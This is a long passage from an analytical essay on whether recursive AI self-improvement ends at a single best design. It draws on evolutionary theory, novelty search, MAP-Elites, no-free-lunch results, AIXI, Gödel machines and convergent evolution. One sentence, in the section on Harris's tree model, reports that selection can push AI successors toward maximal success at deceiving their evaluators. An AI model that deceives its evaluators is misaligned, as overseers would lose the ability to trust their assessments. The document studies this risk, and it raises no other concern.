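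*How AGI could end up being many different specialized AIs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that efficiency matters in real competition, even if a generalist may eventually be able to imitate any specialist. In its chess example, a chatbot that plays worse than a beginner can beat every human player by sending each move to Stockfish, a chess program, and relaying the answer. Efficiency is a good reason to expect chess programs to survive, but a weaker reason to expect independent lines of improvement, because a general system could use Stockfish as a tool and write similar tools for other tasks.

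Strategy stealing also assumes that a strategy works for whoever adopts it, but some strategies depend on a position that only one agent can hold. In Millidge's example, a person cleverer than the US president could issue the same order to rename a lake, and nobody would obey. Timing also matters, since a campaign that won one election may fail in the next. A capable newcomer might eventually buy or win a comparable position, though this takes time and the current holder can resist.

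An advantageous position, such as owning the only port on a coast, protects its holder more than it protects the holder's AI design. The port's owner can install the same AI model as everyone else and still own the port. So when strategy stealing fails because a strategy depends on position, the failure is a better argument against a singleton than against a single design.

The most directly disputed assumption is that general ability includes every special ability. This isn't true of people, since someone with an IQ of 145 is not better at every intellectual task than someone with an IQ of 130. Millidge thinks the assumption is more plausible for AI, because AI systems seem able to learn a wider range of things equally well, and a more capable system might create any specialist it lacked.

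Goldfeder and colleagues appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning algorithm is best for every possible problem. For example, if every sequence of zeros and ones is equally likely, predicting that the last digit will repeat is right half the time, and so is predicting that it will change. If repeats are more common than changes, predicting a repeat works better. The theorem therefore rules out a design that is best in all possible worlds, but there could still be one that is best in the actual world, where many tasks share regularities.

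Their practical argument is stronger. Training a model on several tasks can help when the tasks share a common structure, but it can worsen performance on each task when they compete for the same capacity. Their main example is AlphaFold, which greatly improved the prediction of protein structures with an architecture and training designed for that purpose. More recent evidence comes from *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026), in which Nvidia researchers describe a general model that scored 304 without reinforcement learning specific to code and 502 after five rounds of refining its answers. They then built a model and procedure specifically for the 2026 olympiad, which beat the highest human score.

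So specialising was still worthwhile after o3 beat its specialised predecessor. But a win over human contestants doesn't show that the specialist would beat the next general model. A fair test would compare a specialist and a generalist on the specialist's task, with equal computing budgets, and repeat the comparison with larger budgets. If the specialist's lead shrank towards zero, general ability would be making specialisation unnecessary. If the lead held steady, separate designs would make sense wherever the lead was worth more than the cost of training them.

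Goldfeder and colleagues allow one exception, which brings them close to Millidge's view. They say a general system could match a protein specialist if it developed specialised parts of its own, for instance by sending different inputs to different components. Specialisation would then remain within a single design, and no task would need its own line of development.

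## The view that improvement stops when diversity runs out

Selection can only spread designs that already exist. In Millidge's model, strong selection moves almost the whole population onto the best design present, which leaves nothing more to select between. A process that uses up its variety without renewing it will therefore stall, and the exploration claim starts from this point.

### Fisher's theorem

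The statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher put the idea into mathematical form in 1930. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives a version for a population that reproduces in separate generations. Suppose that type i has a share xᵢ of the population and a fitness fᵢ, and that offspring are exact copies of their parents. The mean fitness is m = Σxᵢfᵢ. One generation later, type i has a share of xᵢfᵢ/m, so the new mean is Σxᵢfᵢ²/m. Subtracting the old mean gives:

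gain in mean fitness = (Σxᵢfᵢ² − m²)/m = variance of fitness / mean fitness

Take three equally common types with fitnesses of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The mean is 1.1 and the variance is (0.01 + 0 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.0067, so the first generation gains about 0.006. The gain then dwindles as the best type takes over:

| Generation | Share of 1.0 | Share of 1.1 | Share of 1.2 | Mean fitness | Next gain |
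|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.100 | 0.0061 |
| 10 | 10.2% | 26.5% | 63.3% | 1.153 | 0.0039 |
| 50 | 0.01% | 1.3% | 98.7% | 1.199 | 0.0001 |
| One type left | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.200 | 0 |

When only one type survives, the variance is zero, so the gain is zero too. Mean fitness can never pass 1.2, the fitness of the best type in the original population, even if a design with a fitness of 5 is possible.

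The theorem assumes that no mutation occurs. To account for mutation, Harris adds a second term for the average difference between parents and offspring. In biology this term is usually negative because most mutations are harmful, so mean fitness can fall. But mutation also supplies new types. Fisher's result therefore proves that selection acting alone must stop, but it does not establish how much new variety a process needs to keep going.

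### Loss by chance

Diversity also shrinks when no type has any advantage. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) gives a formula for this loss in a discussion of AI models that learn from their predecessors' output. It defines diversity as the chance that two members of the population picked at random are of different types. Each of the N members of a new generation copies a parent picked at random from the old one.

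If we pick a member of the new generation at random, put it back and pick again, we get the same individual twice with probability 1/N, and the picks match. Otherwise, the two individuals descend from independent picks from the old generation, so they differ as often as two such picks did. Expected diversity is therefore multiplied by 1 − 1/N each generation. After 100 generations, about 37% of the diversity (0.99¹⁰⁰) is expected to remain if N is 100, and about 90% if N is 1,000.

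Chance can remove even good designs. Suppose a single individual with a 10% advantage appears in a large population and leaves 1.1 offspring on average. If the number of offspring varies at random (a Poisson distribution), the chance that it leaves none is e^(−1.1), or about one in three, and the chance that its line eventually dies out is more than four in five.

Selection usually removes diversity faster than chance does. Foxabbott, in *Diversity Is All You Need (To Converge)*, a company blog post on evolutionary algorithms, gives the time the best member of a population takes to replace all the others. Suppose each step picks two members at random and copies the fitter one over another member. A population of 100 then becomes uniform after about 518 steps, or about five replacements per member. If each step picks the best of three, it takes about 345 steps. Foxabbott compares this takeover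 time with the escape time, the wait for a variant that leads off the current peak. If takeover comes first, the search has to escape from a population of near-copies. James March's model of organisations describes a similar tension among people who learn from one another.

### Deceptive problems

A lack of variety does the most harm when a search's measure of progress rewards moves away from the solution. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a woven finger trap, which tightens when its wearer pulls, so the wearer has to push both fingers further in to get them out. A search that rewarded outward movement would never find the solution. Such problems are called deceptive. The row of nine designs is a small example, because the path from design 3 to design 8 leads through worse designs.

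Lehman and Stanley argue that ambitious goals are especially likely to be deceptive, because the stepping stones to a distant goal need not resemble it and nobody can identify them in advance. They propose rewarding novelty instead of progress toward the goal, since anything that behaves in a new way might be a stepping stone.

The novelty search algorithm compares each new design's behaviour with that of its contemporaries and with a record of unusual past behaviours. A design's novelty is the average distance between its behaviour and the most similar ones in that collection. The most novel designs become the parents of the next ones. With a two-legged robot, for instance, novelty search at first rewards new ways of falling over. Once the search has tried the easy ways to fall, a robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

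They tested this on simulated robots in mazes. A small neural network steered each robot, and the search altered the network's connections. Goal-directed search rewarded a network for how close its robot finished to the exit, so a dead end next to the exit scored well. Novelty search rewarded it for finishing where no robot had finished before. A control assigned rewards at random. The table gives the number of runs that solved each maze:

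| Maze | Novelty search | Goal-directed search | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 trials on average, while goal-directed search needed 56,334. On the hard maze, guiding the search by distance to the exit worked no better than guiding it by a random number.

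The goal-directed runs already had a method for preserving diversity, which protected networks with unusual structures from competition. The search still failed because differently built networks drove their robots into the same dead ends. The measure of novelty also mattered. When Lehman and Stanley defined novelty by the robot's distance from the exit instead of its position, only 11 of 40 runs solved the hard maze. That measure treats a robot in a dead end and a robot on the right path as identical if they are equally far from the exit. The experiments therefore support only the narrower claim that a search needs variety in the features that distinguish dead ends from steps towards a solution.

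In the maze without its outer walls, robots could wander off into empty space and finish somewhere new every time without learning anything about the maze. *Quality Diversity Through Surprise* (2018) argues more generally that a search needs some push towards quality when the space is boundless or the measure of diversity is unrelated to the desired behaviour.

### MAP-Elites

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, supply such a push with an archive, a store of earlier designs from which a search can branch again. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, works as follows:

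1. The user chooses a score, such as a robot's speed, and a few features, such as its height and weight. Dividing each feature into ranges produces a grid of cells.
2. The algorithm generates some random designs, tests them and places each in the cell that matches its features. If two designs belong in the same cell, it keeps the better one.
3. It picks a filled cell at random, makes a changed copy of the design there and tests the copy.
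4. It keeps the copy if the copy's cell is empty or contains a worse design, and otherwise discards it. It then returns to step 3.

A slow, heavy robot therefore never has to compete with a fast, light one. It survives as long as it is the best of its own kind, and any survivor can be the parent of the next improvement.

An archive protects a stepping stone only from designs in other cells, as the row of nine shows. Suppose the search starts at design 1 and each change moves one place. If every design has its own cell, the archive keeps designs 4, 5 and 6 despite their low fitness, and the search reaches design 8. If there are only three cells, for designs 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9, the archive keeps design 3 in the first cell and design 4 in the second. It then rejects design 5 because design 4 is better, so the search never reaches design 8.

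Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to detect whether both halves of an eight-pixel image contained a certain kind of pattern. The grid's two features were a network's total connection cost and how far it divided into separate modules. They ran MAP-Elites and three other methods 20 times each, with equal numbers of trials. MAP-Elites filled more of the grid than a conventional evolutionary algorithm that aimed only at the score, and it also found better single networks. The probability of so large a difference in the best networks by chance was below 1 in 10 million.

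The ancestry of the networks suggests why. Most came from a parent in a nearby cell, but when Mouret and Clune traced four of the final networks back to the start, the lines of descent passed through distant parts of the grid. A search confined to the region where one of these networks ended up might never have found it. In their second experiment, however, which used simulated soft-bodied robots, MAP-Elites produced far more variety but no significant improvement in the fastest robot. They described all their data as preliminary.

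### Open-ended search

A search through a maze can stop at the exit, but Clune, Lehman, Stanley and others are also interested in search that never stops. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes open-endedness as the ability to keep inventing new, interesting and increasingly complex things without a fixed objective or end. The aim includes improving how a system produces novelty, which makes it recursive improvement in the full sense.

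They extend the argument about stepping stones to justify an archive. In a search with no final goal, an old design is never certain to be useless. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019), on which all three worked, favours algorithms that preserve varied behaviours for this reason. It cites Go-Explore, which stores interestingly different stepping stones, returns to them, explores from each and stores what it finds. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) draws on Clune's work for the claim that varied lineages reveal stepping stones that pure exploitation would miss, and its system keeps an archive of self-modifying coding agents.

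Guttenberg, Virgo and Penn (2018), in *On the potential for open-endedness in neural networks*, add that a system that can maintain only one dominant type loses the types it found earlier. It may move from one type to another, but without a memory of earlier types it cannot tell a new one from one it has already visited, so nothing drives it to explore.

However, the grid in MAP-Elites also limits open-endedness. Mouret and Clune acknowledge that it cannot add new kinds of cell, whereas in nature beavers create ponds in which other species can specialise. POET avoids a fixed list of tasks by generating new environments along with the designs that solve them.

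Natural evolution also poses a problem for the strongest form of this view, which holds that open-ended search requires an archive. Evolution has no store of extinct species to restart from. It maintains variety through many species living at once in separate niches, and a bacterium can remain a possible ancestor because it still survives in its niche. The argument therefore supports preserving variety by some means, but not necessarily with an archive. An archive takes few resources in a computer, because a stored design doesn't need food or a niche to persist.

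### Can mutation replace lost variety?

One objection is that lost diversity hardly matters if mutation soon restores it. A process that produces enough new variants will not run out of diversity. In the sampling model, if 1% of copies turn into a type never seen before, the diversity of a population of 100 settles at about 0.66 instead of falling to zero. If only 0.01% do, it settles at about 0.02.

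Whether those differences are enough depends on the problem. Foxabbott summarises proofs about searches for the best string of n zeros and ones. The simplest search stores one string instead of a population. It flips each digit with probability 1/n and keeps the new string if it is at least as good. If every digit contributes separately to the score, this search needs no stored diversity and finds the best string in about e × n × ln n trials, or roughly 1,250 for a string of 100 digits.

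Other problems have a gap just below the best string, so the search must change k particular digits at once to reach it. The number of trials then grows in proportion to nᵏ, where n is the length of the string. For 100 digits, that is on the order of a million trials if k is 3 and ten billion if k is 5.

A varied population can cross the same gap by combining its members. Suppose the best string is all ones and two parents each have three zeros, in different places. The parents differ in six places, so a child that takes each digit from a randomly chosen parent has a (1/2)⁶ chance, or 1 in 64, of being all ones. If the parents have their zeros in the same places, the child can't be all ones without a further mutation. Foxabbott reports that, with a method for keeping the parents varied, the number of trials grows only about as fast as n × ln n.

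Raising the mutation rate only partly makes up for lost diversity. On the problems without a gap, flipping three digits per trial instead of one makes the search about two and a half times slower, because most of the extra changes undo earlier gains. Guttenberg and colleagues note that at still higher rates, populations can pass a threshold beyond which mutation erases what selection has accumulated. So mutation can replace lost diversity on smooth slopes and across narrow gaps, but not across wide ones unless something other than chance picks the changes, as when an AI system makes large, deliberate changes to its successor.

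### What diversity costs

Each trial used on an unpromising design is one fewer for the best design known. In the row of nine, suppose that MAP-Elites has a cell for each design and that each trial tests a random neighbour of a randomly chosen design in the archive. Getting from design 1 to design 8 then takes 55 trials on average. If fitness instead rose steadily to design 8, MAP-Elites would still need an average of 55 trials, but a search that tested only neighbours of its current best design would need 13. On the original row, that search would never reach design 8 because it could not cross the valley.

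In the soft robot experiments, conventional algorithms put all their trials into a few cells and came closer to the best known robot for those cells than MAP-Elites did, because MAP-Elites had to spread the same number of trials over a 128 by 128 grid. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, concede that MAP-Elites needs a great many trials and try to reduce the number. They suggest that the best designs in different cells probably have much in common genetically, so a search can use what those designs share. If they are right, a wide range of behaviours may come from a fairly narrow range of designs.

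Recent work with language models that write and revise programs strengthens the objection for some tasks. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) found that simple methods did about as well as complex evolutionary ones at improving mathematical bounds when both searched the same space of programs. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) found that on mathematics benchmarks, adjusting the numerical settings of one program from the middle of a run often matched or beat the run's final result. In those runs, ordinary tuning could have produced most of the later improvement. However, neither study isolates the effect of diversity, and the second result concerns the stage after a run has found a good structure.

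Varying the starting points may be a way to add diversity with fewer trials. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) recommends beginning an AI-guided search for better computer systems from three to five different programs. In one of its cases, the search did better from a simple program than from a stronger one, which had confined it to small refinements. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) lists experiments, including some on deceptive problems and problems with few rewards, in which algorithms that preserve diversity found better single solutions than conventional search. It therefore makes sense to do without diversity when the score is a reliable guide and each trial takes a lot of resources. On a deceptive problem, following the score may save trials but leave the search stuck at a poor solution.

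### Very large networks

The last objection is that bad local optima may be rare in very large neural networks. A network is stuck only if every small change to its weights makes it worse, and a large network can change in very many directions. If each direction independently had an even chance of making the network worse, a network with ten directions would be stuck at 1 point in 1,024, and a network with 1,000 directions at fewer than 1 in 10³⁰⁰. The directions in a real network are not independent, so this calculation only illustrates why size might help. Guttenberg and colleagues reviewed results which suggest that computing time and data limit the training of large networks, and that the training method does not saturate. These results fit the objection, but they don't directly measure how common bad local optima are.

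Where it holds, the objection applies to adjusting weights towards a score that is a fair guide to what the developer wants. It applies less well when the score is deceptive. In the maze experiments, goal-directed search was free to add connections, and its successful networks on the medium maze had 67 on average, compared with 25 for novelty search. It still failed in 37 of 40 runs on the hard maze, because a dead end beside the exit earns the same reward however large the network is. Those networks were tiny by current standards, so the results don't show what happens at scale. But developers also have to choose an architecture, training data and the score itself. They can't follow a smooth slope to these choices as they can when adjusting weights, and testing one choice can take a whole training run.

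## Does a single best design exist in principle?

The landscapes described so far have a highest peak only because someone drew them that way. Expecting improvement to end at one design requires a reason to think real landscapes are similar, and mathematics might supply that reason. Researchers have proved some designs optimal, but only relative to something such as a mix of problems, a programming language or a set of axioms.

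### No free lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues cite the "no free lunch" theorem about learning in their case for specialised AI. Wolpert and Macready proved the version for search in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), showing that if a search method does better on one class of problems, it does worse on another. If every possible landscape counts equally, all search methods perform equally well on average, provided that none tests a design twice.

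Three designs in a row are enough to show this. Each design either works (1) or fails (0), so there are eight possible landscapes. A search can test two designs and succeeds if at least one works. Both searches below test design 1 first. If it fails, the near search tries design 2 and the far search tries design 3.

| Designs 1, 2, 3 | Near search | Far search |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | fails | fails |
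| 0, 0, 1 | fails | succeeds |
| 0, 1, 0 | succeeds | fails |
| 0, 1, 1 | succeeds | succeeds |
| 1, 0, 0 | succeeds | succeeds |
| 1, 0, 1 | succeeds | succeeds |
| 1, 1, 0 | succeeds | succeeds |
| 1, 1, 1 | succeeds | succeeds |

Each search succeeds on six of the eight landscapes. The far search follows the sensible rule that the neighbour of a failed design will probably fail too, but the rule loses as often as it wins. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, gives the example of two searches for a low value, one heading downhill and the other uphill. Across all landscapes, the downhill search's wins and losses against the uphill search balance when each is weighted by its margin.

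The usual reply is that real-world problems are not drawn uniformly from all possible problems. For example, suppose that design 2 never differs from both of its neighbours, which rules out the landscapes 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1. The far search then succeeds on five of the six remaining landscapes, and the near search on four. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* derives the exact conditions under which all methods tie and concludes that there is no reason to expect them to hold. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that the no-free-lunch result almost disappears when designs vary continuously.

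Wolpert agrees that the uniform draw is only a mathematical tool, but warns that a non-uniform world does not by itself favour any particular method. If the world instead excludes 0, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 0, the near search leads by five to four. A method's performance depends on how well it fits the probabilities of the problems it will meet. Scientists rely on such a fit whenever they test methods on fresh data and choose the one that does best. Averaged equally over all possible problems, choosing the one that does worst would work just as well.

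So a design can still be the best for a fixed mix of problems, but others may be equally good. In the world where the far search succeeds five times out of six, a search that tests design 3 and then design 1 succeeds just as often, and no search can do better. The mix of problems may also change if new designs create new niches.

### AIXI

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed an agent, AIXI, that does not need to know which world it is in. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every computer program that could be generating what it has observed, and gives a program of length L bits a weight of 2^(−L), so simpler explanations count for more. It takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

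Suppose two programs fit the evidence so far, one 10 bits long and the other 13, so the shorter one has 8 times the weight. The shorter program predicts a reward of 0.3 for action A and 0.4 for action B. The longer one predicts 1 for A and 0 for B. The weighted averages are about 0.38 for A and 0.36 for B, so AIXI chooses A, even though the more likely program predicts a higher reward for B.

Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent can get more reward in one environment without getting less in another. AIXI also has the highest possible Legg-Hutter intelligence, which is an agent's average reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight. On these grounds, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) presents AIXI as a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, but calls it more a definition than an algorithm.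 No computer can run AIXI exactly, though programs can approximate it.

Neither result means that AIXI would be the best agent on Earth. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a self-driving car, which nobody should want AIXI to control. Google's system would drive better because it starts with knowledge of our environment, whereas AIXI would have to learn about roads from scratch. As in the no-free-lunch theorems, an agent suited to one environment can outperform an agent designed for all environments.

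A deeper problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in, so AIXI's weights depend on the choice of reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. The choice matters little for pure prediction, because changing the machine changes the limit on the number of errors only by a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that AIXI has no such guarantee.

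Their proof uses a reference machine that gives a large weight to a punishing world. This world behaves normally as long as the agent follows some fixed policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. Suppose the agent must predict a string of zeros and ones, and the policy gets every third digit right, for an average reward of 1/3. On a suitable machine, the punishing world has about 91% of the weight. Departing from the policy can then yield at most about 0.09 on average, even if every other possible world gives the maximum reward. AIXI therefore keeps to the policy and does worse than random guessing, which would average 1/2. It never discovers the mistake, because it could only tell the punishing world from a normal one by departing from the policy.

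This kind of AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible intelligence when measured on an ordinary reference machine. Conversely, any policy that a computer can follow, even doing nothing, gets almost the highest possible score on some reference machine. Pareto optimality can't identify a best policy either, because Leike and Hutter proved that every policy has it. Wherever a rival acts differently from a given policy, some computable environment rewards the policy forever and punishes the rival forever, so the rival can't do at least as well in every environment.

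Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, but it is hard to dismiss them as contrived because nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. One proposal is to accept only machines that need few extra bits to run a standard machine's programs. But the machine in the example needs at most four, and someone would still have to choose the standard machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. Two AIXI agents with different reference machines are each optimal by their own measure and may behave very differently.

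Leike and Hutter trace the failure to too little exploration. An agent that values early rewards more than distant ones has to start exploiting what it knows before it has learned enough, so its initial bias persists. Researchers have designed a variant with extra exploration whose average performance approaches the optimum on any reference machine. However, it has to take actions that it calculates are probably dangerous, and it can meet the guarantee by falling into a trap that leaves it no better option. The bias also fades for a sufficiently far-sighted agent in some worlds where it can always recover from a mistake. These results support part of the exploration claim, but they concern exploration by one agent, so they do not show that improvement needs many different designs.

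### The Gödel machine

AIXI is a fixed ideal that never changes its own method. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a program that can rewrite any part of itself, which makes it a direct model of recursive improvement. It starts with ordinary problem-solving code, a routine that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function that defines success.

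The routine generates possible rewrites of the program and tries to prove that switching to each one now has higher expected utility than leaving the program unchanged. Once the routine finds a valid proof, the program makes the switch. The rewrite can replace the routine that found it.

If the machine leaves its program unchanged, it can still find a better rewrite later. Suppose the current code would earn 50 if it never changed, and a proposed rewrite would earn 60. If further search would find a rewrite that earns 75, after allowing for the delay, the machine cannot prove that the first rewrite is better than waiting. It therefore keeps searching, whereas a program that accepted every improvement would switch at once. This is why Schmidhuber describes each self-rewrite as globally optimal, with no local maxima.

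The theorem compares a rewrite only with what the same machine would otherwise go on to find, given its utility function, axioms and initial proof search, not with every possible program. Two Gödel machines with different axioms could therefore become quite different programs, even if each had a valid proof for every rewrite. Schmidhuber also describes a version that accepts any rewrite it can prove to be no worse, which would let a machine move among designs of equal value.

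A Gödel machine also can't adopt an improvement unless it can prove that the change is worthwhile. Kurt Gödel showed that some true statements can't be proved from a given set of axioms. Other statements have proofs that would take too long to find. It may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the small effort. Proving that a new architecture will learn better from an uncertain world is likely to be much harder, and later systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine rely on tests instead. A machine at design 3 in the row of nine, whose axioms covered only the neighbouring designs, could prove nothing about design 8.

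### Tasks with no fastest program

Some self-improvement comes to an end. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) gives the example of a program that makes other programs faster and then works on its own code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more passes there would be nothing left to gain. But this stopping point is specific to that program and its techniques, and a program with other techniques could stop at a different point.

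Yampolskiy also points out that once computers have completely solved a problem, as they have with draughts, no program can improve on the solution. Programs that play perfectly can still have different designs, though we might try to break the tie by calling the fastest one the best.

For some tasks there is no fastest program. The computer scientist Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that for some computable functions, every program has an alternative that is faster on all but finitely many inputs. For one such function, any program has an alternative that takes at most half as many steps, another that takes at most a quarter as many, and so on without end. The gains can be far larger for other functions, including one where a program that takes a million steps on an input has an alternative that takes about 20.

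Blum's theorem shows that some tasks have no best program, but it has limited relevance to AI. The functions in the proof are artificial, and many other functions may have a fastest program. The speed-up can also fail on finitely many inputs, which could include every input that anyone will ever use. The theorem also does not imply that lines of improvement branch, since a single line could follow the same sequence of speed-ups forever.

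### Survival of the flattest

A landscape can have a single highest peak and still not lead a population to it. Harris, whose version of Fisher's theorem leaves out mutation, also analyses a biological model that includes it. Offspring differ from their parents at random, and fitness falls away from each peak in a bell curve. The population around a peak multiplies in each generation by

growth = height × [2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]^(d/2)

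Here d is the number of dimensions in which designs vary, and ν is the variance of the mutations divided by the square of the peak's width. A narrow peak has a high ν, because more offspring land on its lower slopes. In two dimensions the exponent is 1. If two peaks are too far apart for offspring to cross between them, the formula gives these results:

| | Height | ν | Fraction of height kept | Growth |
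|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow peak | 1.0 | 1 | 2/(3 + √5) = 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Broad peak | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2/(2.1 + √0.41) = 0.73 | 0.44 |

Only relative growth affects the two populations' shares. The ratio of the broad peak's population to the narrow peak's rises by about 15% each generation, so from an equal start it exceeds 900 to 1 after 50 generations. The best single design is on the narrow peak, but its offspring are usually much worse. Biologists call the broad peak's advantage "survival of the flattest", and Harris cites experiments on viruses that confirmed it.

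The outcome depends on how much offspring vary. If the variance of the mutations falls to a hundredth of its former value, growth is about 0.90 on the narrow peak and 0.58 on the broad one, so selection favours the narrow peak. If a process becomes more accurate at copying itself, selection can therefore come to favour a different design, even if the landscape stays the same.

### A tree of self-designing programs

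Harris thinks random mutation is a poor model of AI systems that design their successors, since a successor may have little in common with its parent. He replaces the fitness landscape with a tree that grows from one starting program. Each program produces various successors with fixed probabilities, and no line returns to an earlier program. A program's fitness is the computing power that people allocate to its descendants. People therefore control fitness, but not which successors a program proposes.

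Without further assumptions, fitness in this model does not have to rise. The simplest counterexample is a tree with no branches, where each program has only one possible successor and that successor is less fit. Fitness can then fall towards zero, because there are no alternatives to select.

When the tree does branch, a program's long-run success depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, the long-run average factor by which its line of descendants multiplies each generation. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's line is three times as large as B's. After three generations, B's line is larger by 4 to 3, and after ten, by 512 to 3. The lineage exponents are 1 for A and 2 for B.

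B is a stepping stone, and it wins because its line survives long enough to benefit from its better descendants. The model tracks expected shares, so chance never eliminates a line. In a small population, or if a developer dropped the weaker program after one test, B might leave no descendants.

Harris proves that fitness converges if it has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original but produces only further copies. The population's mean fitness then approaches the highest reachable value, and almost the whole population ends up arbitrarily close to it.

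The reason is that locked copies keep the fitness of the program they copy, while unlocked programs keep losing part of their output to new locked copies. Suppose η is 0.1 and the highest reachable fitness is 2. The unlocked population can then multiply by at most 0.9 × 2, or 1.8, per generation. Locked copies of a program with a fitness of 1.95 multiply by 1.95, so over 100 generations they gain a factor of about 3,000 on the unlocked programs. In the long run, locked copies make up almost the entire population, and almost no program still designs anything new. The locked copies preserve a good design, as an archive would, but no search can branch from them.

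Of these results, this one comes closest to proving that self-designing AI has an end point, but the highest reachable value depends on where the process starts. In one of Harris's examples, the starting program has a fitness of 1 and each successor is either better or worse than its parent. Fitness changes by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the next, and so on. A line that improves at every step approaches a fitness of 2, but one that gets worse at the first step can never exceed 1, even if it improves at every later step. If two companies began with the two different first successors, each could converge on its own highest value, and the gap between them would never close.

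How much the starting program matters depends on how widely programs vary their successors. A program counts as reachable if the process has any chance of producing it. If every program had a tiny chance of producing any other kind of program, the highest reachable value would be the same from every starting program, though reaching it might take longer than the age of the universe.

Fitness can also converge without the designs converging. Like Millidge's exp(βS) model, Harris's theorem treats designs with equal fitness as equally successful, however different they are. Two separate branches could both approach a fitness of 2 with programs that have nothing else in common. Every generation consists of new programs, and Harris notes that in some cases their distribution among lines of descent never settles, even though fitness does.

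The condition that fitness has an upper limit is plausible, since Yampolskiy lists physical limits on computation. Without an upper limit, programs with little or no fitness can keep reappearing in large numbers even while mean fitness reaches ever higher values. The fittest program is also best only by the measure people use to allocate computing power. Harris shows that if this measure rewards both real capability and success at deceiving evaluators, and the two evolve independently, selection drives both to their highest reachable values.

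The model leaves out interaction between AI systems, including the merging of code from different lines. It also fixes each program's fitness, as Millidge's model does, and this assumption matters most for the end-point claim. If fitness instead depended on how common each program was (frequency-dependent selection), there might be no fixed highest value for the population to approach.

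## Do evolution and technology arrive at the same designs twice?

In Harris's model, two lines of self-designing programs can end at different levels of fitness because their first steps differed. The obvious test of whether real processes depend so heavily on early steps is to run one more than once and compare the results. In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to the distant past and letting it play again to see whether the present living world reappeared. Even after a million replays, he wrote, "I doubt that anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again".

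Gould drew on the Burgess Shale fossils, which date from the Cambrian period, about 500 million years ago. *Alternative Pathways in Astrobiology* explains that many of these sea animals had body plans unlike any alive today, and that only a few of the plans survived the extinctions that followed. Gould argued that if other animals had survived, modern animals would look quite different.

Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, point out that Gould described replaying the tape of life in two ways. In one, the tape restarts from exactly the same state, so any difference in outcome comes from chance events such as mutations. In the other, the starting state is slightly different, and the question is how far the effects spread. Biologists have since run small versions of both.

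### Repeated inventions

Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist, used much of the same evidence as Gould to argue that evolution does repeat itself. His case rests on traits that evolved independently in separate lineages. The best-known is the camera eye, in which a lens focuses an image on a light-sensitive layer. Humans and octopuses both have one, although their last common ancestor had at most a very simple light detector. Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, gives the microscopic example of bacteria and archaea, two ancient groups of single-celled organisms that each evolved a rotary motor to turn a whip-like tail.

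*Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression* (2026), a study of fish in extreme habitats, summarises Conway Morris's reasoning. He compared evolution to a drop of water that follows the easiest path downhill and always ends up in the ocean. Life on Earth has a finite set of niches, he argued, and each niche poses problems with a finite number of engineering solutions. Even if he is right, this is weaker than the end-point claim, because it implies a limited list of good designs, with one or a few for each niche. A world with octopuses, pitcher plants and people could be fully consistent with that.

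The repeated inventions are also less alike than they first appear. In a human eye, nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a hole in that layer of cells, which creates a blind spot. In an octopus eye, the fibres run behind the cells, so there is no blind spot. Birds, bats and insects all fly, but their wings are built differently. Blount and colleagues discuss the woodpecker and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, which both find grubs inside dead wood and dig them out to eat. The woodpecker uses a hammering beak and a long, bristly tongue, while the aye-aye uses chisel-like teeth and a long, flexible finger. Birds have no teeth or hands and primates have no beaks, so each lineage adapted the parts it had.

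Whether this counts as convergence depends on what is compared, because the two animals evolved the same function but different means of performing it. *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence* (2026) notes that similar traits may also evolve through different genetic mechanisms.

### Counting what happened only once

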